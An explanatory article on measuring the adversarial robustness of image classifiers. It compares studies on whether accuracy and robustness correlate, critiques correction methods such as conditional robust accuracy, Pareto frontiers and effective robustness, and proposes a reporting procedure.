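### Are less accurate networks harder to attack?

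Two studies of undefended ImageNet networks reached opposite conclusions about whether more accurate networks are more robust. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, found that fooling more accurate networks generally took larger perturbations. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, found that the most accurate networks could be fooled with the smallest perturbations.

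| | Rozsa and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 8 | 18 |
| Clean accuracy | 57% to 75% | 41.5% to 82.7% |
| Images | 10,000 training images that all eight networks classify correctly | 1,000 validation images, minus each network's own errors |
| Attacks | One gradient, followed in a straight line | Mainly iterative attacks |
| Target | Any wrong class, or the runner-up | Mainly a random wrong class |

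Both studies measured average distances on correctly classified images, so neither compared robust accuracy. The choice of images probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Su and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their experiment on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly.

The attacks are a likelier cause. Rozsa and colleagues computed the gradient once and moved along it until the label changed. A straight line can pass far from the nearest part of the decision boundary, especially if the gradient soon changes direction. Their accurate networks may only have been harder to fool with a crude attack. When Su and colleagues aimed a one-step attack at a chosen class, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, while iterative attacks succeeded almost every time. Huang and colleagues found that survival under a short attack was a poor predictor of the damage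 from a longer one.

A different weakness of the 2018 study is that it measured distances to a random class, which can be much larger than the minimal adversarial distance. For example, turning a picture of one dog breed into a teapot usually takes a larger change than turning it into another breed. The 2016 study used training images, which may also matter because accurate networks may fit those images unusually well. Neither study separates these effects.

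Su and colleagues summarised their ℓ∞ results in a formula:

average distance = 0.062 + 0.029 ln(1 − A(0)).

The formula gives a distance of 0.038 for AlexNet, a 2012 network with 56.9% accuracy, and 0.011 for NASNet, the most accurate of the 18 networks. Halving the error rate shortens the predicted distance by 0.02. The formula can't hold for much better networks, since it reaches zero at about 88% accuracy and the best standard ImageNet model now has 91%.

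A bigger problem is that they fitted the formula to only the six networks on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other network beats on both accuracy and distance. Of any two networks on the frontier, the more accurate one must be less robust, because otherwise it would beat the other on both measures. The fitted line was therefore bound to slope downward, regardless of the results for the other twelve networks.

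Low accuracy alone evidently does not make a network hard to attack. MobileNet-0.50-160 has 59.1% accuracy, close to AlexNet's, but was among the most vulnerable networks on every measure, while AlexNet was the most robust. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were slightly more robust in ℓ∞, and the deeper ResNet and Inception networks were also more accurate. Su and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more to robustness than size.

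The ℓ2 results have an additional bias. Su and colleagues divided each ℓ2 distance by the number of pixels to allow for different image sizes. But if every pixel changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 norm grows only with the square root of that number. Dividing by the full number therefore makes networks that take larger images look less robust, and the more accurate networks often take larger images.

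A much larger comparison favours the 2016 finding. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 ImageNet models and found a positive rank correlation between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness. They attacked each model at 8/255 with a one-step attack and with ten-step PGD. Their robustness score was the geometric mean of the two robust accuracies, each divided by clean accuracy.

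The same data also contain the opposite pattern. For eleven architectures with both a standard and an adversarially trained version, adversarial training lowered average accuracy from 82% to 74% and raised the robustness score from 0.12 to 0.52. The sign of the correlation between accuracy and robustness therefore depends on which models are included. It can be positive across a large collection of models even when the more robust version in each pair is less accurate.

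Some of the scores may also be too high. A recipe of long training and heavy data augmentation, without adversarial examples, raised the average score of 19 networks from 0.12 to 0.47, nearly the level of adversarial training. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe moves decision boundaries away from the data, but it might instead inflate the scores by making gradients less useful to a short attack. They report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions overall, which makes the correlation more credible but doesn't rule out inflated scores for this recipe.

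### How far apart leaderboard models are

The loss of clean accuracy is clearer among defended models. Bunzel compared the 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards with standard models. The table lists clean accuracies in per cent and mean gaps in percentage points.

| Leaderboard | Models | Range of clean accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to standard model of same or similar architecture |
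|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 44.7–95.2 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 88.0–95.7 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 53.8–85.2 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 52.9–81.5 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

(The ranges follow from the smallest and largest gaps in Bunzel's tables. Some of the figure captions give narrower ranges, which the tables contradict.)

The gap to the best standard model overstates how much robust training lowers clean accuracy, because that model often has a better architecture. The last column is a fairer estimate, although about half of its comparisons use a related architecture instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points. Only two of the 186 models beat their matched standard model, each by 0.4 points.

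Large differences in clean accuracy are common. On three of the four leaderboards, the most and least accurate models are at least 28 points apart.

The 44.7% clean accuracy is correct. It belongs to a small five-layer network from 2019. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) introduced the network, along with a training method that makes robustness easier to prove. RobustBench lists it with 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its robust accuracy is provably at least 32.24%, so the true value is within 0.4 points of the AutoAttack result.

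An adversarially trained network on the same leaderboard has 92.80% clean accuracy, more than twice that of the weak network, but at most 29.35% robust accuracy. The weak network is therefore certain to be more accurate at 8/255, and the two accuracy curves must cross below that budget. Its robust accuracy is also well above the 10% that a constant classifier would get. Still, the weak network is a poor choice overall, since the best model on the leaderboard has more than twice its accuracy on both measures.

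### Dividing by clean accuracy

Conditional robust accuracy, A(ε)/A(0), is the simplest correction. Hesse and colleagues use it to make their robustness measure less dependent on clean accuracy. But it overcorrects, so on ImageNet a constant classifier would rank first despite being right on only one image in a thousand.

The score also overstates the robustness of weak models that do respond to their input. The five-layer network keeps 73% of its correct predictions at 8/255, while the network with 92.80% clean accuracy keeps 32%. In an early 2024 version of the leaderboard with 95 entries, the five-layer network ranked 88th by robust accuracy but would have ranked seventh by conditional robust accuracy.

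Conditional robust accuracy covers different inputs for each model, because it counts only the inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack. Suppose a strong model is right on 95 of 100 inputs and stays right on 50 of them under attack, while a weak model is right on 60 and stays right on 45. Their conditional robust accuracies are 53% and 75%, so the weak model looks far more robust. But if the strong model is also right on the weak model's 60 inputs and stays right on 48 of them under attack, it scores 80% on those inputs, compared with the weak model's 75%.

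| Inputs | Number | Strong model keeps | Weak model keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right before the attack | 60 | 48 | 45 |
| Only the strong model right | 35 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither right | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 45 |

The strong model is now ahead on the shared inputs, by 80% to 75%, and overall, by 50% to 45%. Its ratio is low because it also classifies 35 harder inputs correctly and misclassifies nearly all of them under attack. The weak model gets those inputs wrong even without an attack, so they don't lower its ratio. If the strong model had also got them wrong without an attack, its ratio would have risen from 53% to 80%, even though it would have been a worse model.

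The totals alone aren't enough to tell whether this has happened. The strong model keeps 50 inputs, at most 35 of them from the second row, so it keeps between 15 and 50 of the shared inputs, or 25% to 83%. The weak model's 75% falls within that range, so determining which model is ahead on the shared inputs requires results for individual inputs.

### Scoring on shared inputs

Scoring both models only on the inputs that both classify correctly removes this selection effect. The 2016 study and the second experiment of Su and colleagues used this method. The comparison tests whether the weak model's predictions on those inputs are more robust than the strong model's.

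A constant classifier still gets a perfect score. If it always answers "cat", the shared inputs are the cats that the other model classifies correctly, and no perturbation changes the constant classifier's answer on them. An evaluator can detect this by counting how many classes the shared inputs come from. A weak classifier that isn't constant may have the same problem if most of its correct predictions belong to two or three classes.

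Shared inputs also tend to be easy, and each added model can only reduce their number. With 18 networks, only 327 of 1,000 images remained. Adding one very weak model can therefore change the scores of all the others.

Comparing models in pairs keeps more inputs but can produce contradictory rankings. Suppose three images are each classified correctly by only two of three models: image 1 by P and Q, image 2 by Q and R, and image 3 by R and P. Under attack, only P still classifies image 1 correctly, only Q image 2, and only R image 3. P then beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, although all three have the same clean and robust accuracy.

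Small samples also make the comparison less reliable. If b inputs survive only with the first model and c only with the second, chance alone typically produces a difference of about √(b + c) in the number of surviving inputs. In the 100-input example, the weak model's 45 surviving inputs might all be among the strong model's 48. The models would then differ on three inputs, and chance alone would produce a difference of about √3 ≈ 1.7, so a lead of three is weak evidence of a real difference.

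Shared-input results are most useful as part of a breakdown of the total. The strong model leads by five inputs overall, three from shared inputs and two from inputs that only it classified correctly. The same breakdown can explain why a weak model leads. If the lead comes from shared inputs, the weak model is more robust on those inputs. If it comes from inputs that only the weak model classifies correctly, the two models have learned to recognise different things.

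### Matching clean accuracy first

An evaluator can also adjust the models until their clean accuracy is equal. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues propose this for randomized smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), since the noise level σ can easily be adjusted to trade accuracy for robustness. They object to the usual practice of comparing methods at the same σ, because their clean accuracies can still be very different.

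Their clearest example compares two types of noise on CIFAR-10. Theory says that uniform noise is better than Gaussian noise against ℓ1 attacks.

| Noise | σ | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius in ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 76.4% | 0.430 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 86.4% | 0.331 |
| Uniform | 1.00 | 75.2% | 0.967 |

Gaussian noise seems to give more robustness than uniform noise at equal σ, but uniform noise gives more than twice the average certified radius when clean accuracy is nearly equal. The comparison at equal σ is misleading partly because uniform noise with σ = 0.25 cannot certify any ℓ1 radius above √3σ, or 0.43, however stable the predictions are.

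Matching models on clean accuracy can also show that a method's advantage does not come from sacrificing clean accuracy. Nandi and colleagues compared plain Gaussian training with a method that also rewards consistent predictions across noisy copies of an image. At about 64% to 65% clean accuracy, the average radius was 0.508 for plain training and 0.707 for the consistency method. The consistency method led at all seven accuracy levels they tested, but by 0.27 at 46% and only 0.09 at 74%, so the size of an advantage depends on the accuracy level chosen. Even at equal clean accuracy, a method with a larger average radius may not be better at every radius, because the average favours gains on easy images.

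Matching clean accuracy is harder for ordinary networks. Changing the training budget changes clean accuracy, but requires training a new network each time. A released model's clean accuracy is fixed. It may also be impossible to make a weak model as accurate as a strong one, in which case the evaluator has to make the strong one less accurate.

How the evaluator matches the models' clean accuracy can decide which one wins. In the 100-input example, suppose the evaluator discards 35 of the strong model's 95 correct answers at random, leaving 60, the same as the weak model. On average, 50 × 60/95, or about 32, of those stay correct under attack, so the weak model wins with 45. Conditional robust accuracy makes this same comparison. It assumes that the strong model would gain no robustness by losing clean accuracy, but retraining it at a larger budget might lower its clean accuracy to 60 and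 leave its robust accuracy above 45.

A matched comparison should therefore use the best version of each method at the chosen accuracy. Even then, the two models may classify different inputs correctly, so the breakdown by shared inputs is still needed.

### Keeping the undominated models

Bunzel argues against combining clean and robust accuracy into one number and instead plots them against each other. An evaluator can then discard every dominated model, meaning one for which another model is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier.

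Comparing models by dominance works well for weak models with no particular strength. The best model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard dominates the five-layer network by a wide margin. But in a comparison limited to the five-layer network and the network with 92.80% clean accuracy, neither dominates the other. Whether a model is on the frontier therefore depends as much on the other models in the comparison as on the model itself.

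The frontier also depends on the budget. At 32/255, none of the three CIFAR-10 models of Shaeiri and colleagues dominates another, because the models with higher clean accuracy have lower robust accuracy. Two of them dominate a constant classifier. At a budget where the robust accuracy of all three falls below the constant classifier's 10%, the constant classifier would join the frontier.

A stricter test also removes any model that does worse on both measures than a random choice between two others. Suppose one model has 90% clean and 20% robust accuracy, and another has 50% and 40%. Choosing between them by coin toss for each input gives an expected clean accuracy of 70% and, provided the attacker can't predict the coin, a robust accuracy of at least 30%. A third model with 65% and 25% is on the frontier, since neither of the other two dominates it, but the coin toss beats it on both measures.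 The models that pass this test are the ones that give the highest overall accuracy for some share of attacked inputs, so a practitioner who can estimate that share can choose among them.

Small differences can put a model on the frontier by accident. A model whose clean accuracy is 0.1 points higher than every other model's is always on the frontier, even if its robust accuracy is zero. Measurement error can also put a model there wrongly, because a better attack could remove it.

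### Measuring against an expected trend

Another correction is to compare a model's robustness with what its clean accuracy would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call the difference effective robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They studied 204 ImageNet models, mainly on new photographs collected differently from the original test images.

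They start from an example. One model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new images, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets, but Taori and colleagues want to call the first one more robust because it loses less. Comparing losses directly would favour weak models, so they estimate how much accuracy a model should have on the new images. They fit a trend β to 78 standard models, after rescaling the accuracies so that the trend is nearly a straight line. The effective robustness of a model f is then

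ρ(f) = accuracy on the new images − β(accuracy on the original images).

A standard model should have an effective robustness of about zero whether it is weak or strong. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of the usual data, accuracy fell but effective robustness on one set of new images did not change. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) treats this independence from accuracy as an important property of the measure, and uses the measure to study why models trained on images with captions cope well with new kinds of photograph.

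A change in training can improve effective robustness even if it lowers accuracy on both sets of images, as long as accuracy on the new images falls less than expected. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the changed model's accuracy on the new images minus the original model's. They consider a change useful only if both measures are positive.

Their results for adversarially trained networks show why the second measure is necessary. On short video clips, where a model must classify the worst of several nearly identical frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, so they did better than expected for networks with such low clean accuracy. But their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, meaning they were less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary networks they were derived from.

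The method transfers poorly to adversarial attacks at large budgets. Undefended networks have almost no accuracy at 8/255, so the trend β is close to zero at every clean accuracy. Effective robustness then nearly equals robust accuracy and no longer corrects for differences in clean accuracy. The rescaling that Taori and colleagues use is also undefined when accuracy is exactly zero.

On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget that leaves an undefended network with no accuracy, a constant classifier has an effective robustness of 10 points. Its relative robustness compared with that network is also 10 points, so it passes both tests.

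Fitting the trend to adversarially trained models instead would avoid a flat line, but few such models are weak. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in early 2024, the least accurate model had 44.73% clean accuracy and the next had 78.91%. A trend fitted to the other models would give little indication of what to expect at 44.73%. Taori and colleagues warn that the expected accuracy may follow other trends for other kinds of change, and may depend on architecture as well as clean accuracy.

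### A reporting procedure

Every correction can mislead, so an evaluator should report the uncorrected curves first and use the corrections to explain them. The procedure below covers the main problems.

1. Choose the norms and the range of budgets before running any attacks, and explain the choice. The upper end should be a budget at which the correct label still holds. For CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 8/255 is widely accepted, 16/255 is disputed and 32/255 is too large.

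2. Measure the minimal adversarial distance for each test image in each norm, using a minimum-norm attack or a search over ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* used a binary search with 20 attack steps at each budget, each step 0.15 times the budget. Run more steps and other attacks wherever the ranking is close. RobustBench shows the lowest robust accuracy known for each model and accepts results from attacks designed for a specific model, because a standard attack can miss weaknesses.

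3. Draw the full robustness curves, with a separate plot for each norm. Mark each model's clean accuracy at ε = 0 and draw a horizontal line at the majority-class accuracy. Give the crossing budgets, and note where each curve falls below the line.

4. At one or two budgets within the chosen range, divide the test images into those that both models classify correctly without an attack, those that only one does, and those that neither does. Report how many in each group survive with each model, and how many classes the shared images come from.

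5. If the weak model is ahead, try to confirm the order with a certified lower bound for the weak model and an attack on the strong one. Otherwise, describe the lead as an estimate.

6. Publish the prediction and the distances for every image. Other researchers can then calculate the curves, conditional robust accuracy, shared-input results and frontiers without repeating the attacks.

The published figures show that the weak five-layer network's robust accuracy exceeds that of the strong network, which has 92.80% clean accuracy, starting at some ℓ∞ budget below 8/255. At 8/255, the weak network has at least 32.2% robust accuracy, compared with at most 29.4% for the strong network and 10% for a constant classifier. The leaderboard does not give the exact budget where the ranking changes, the results in other norms or the number of shared images that survive. Finding those would require new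 attacks on both networks.
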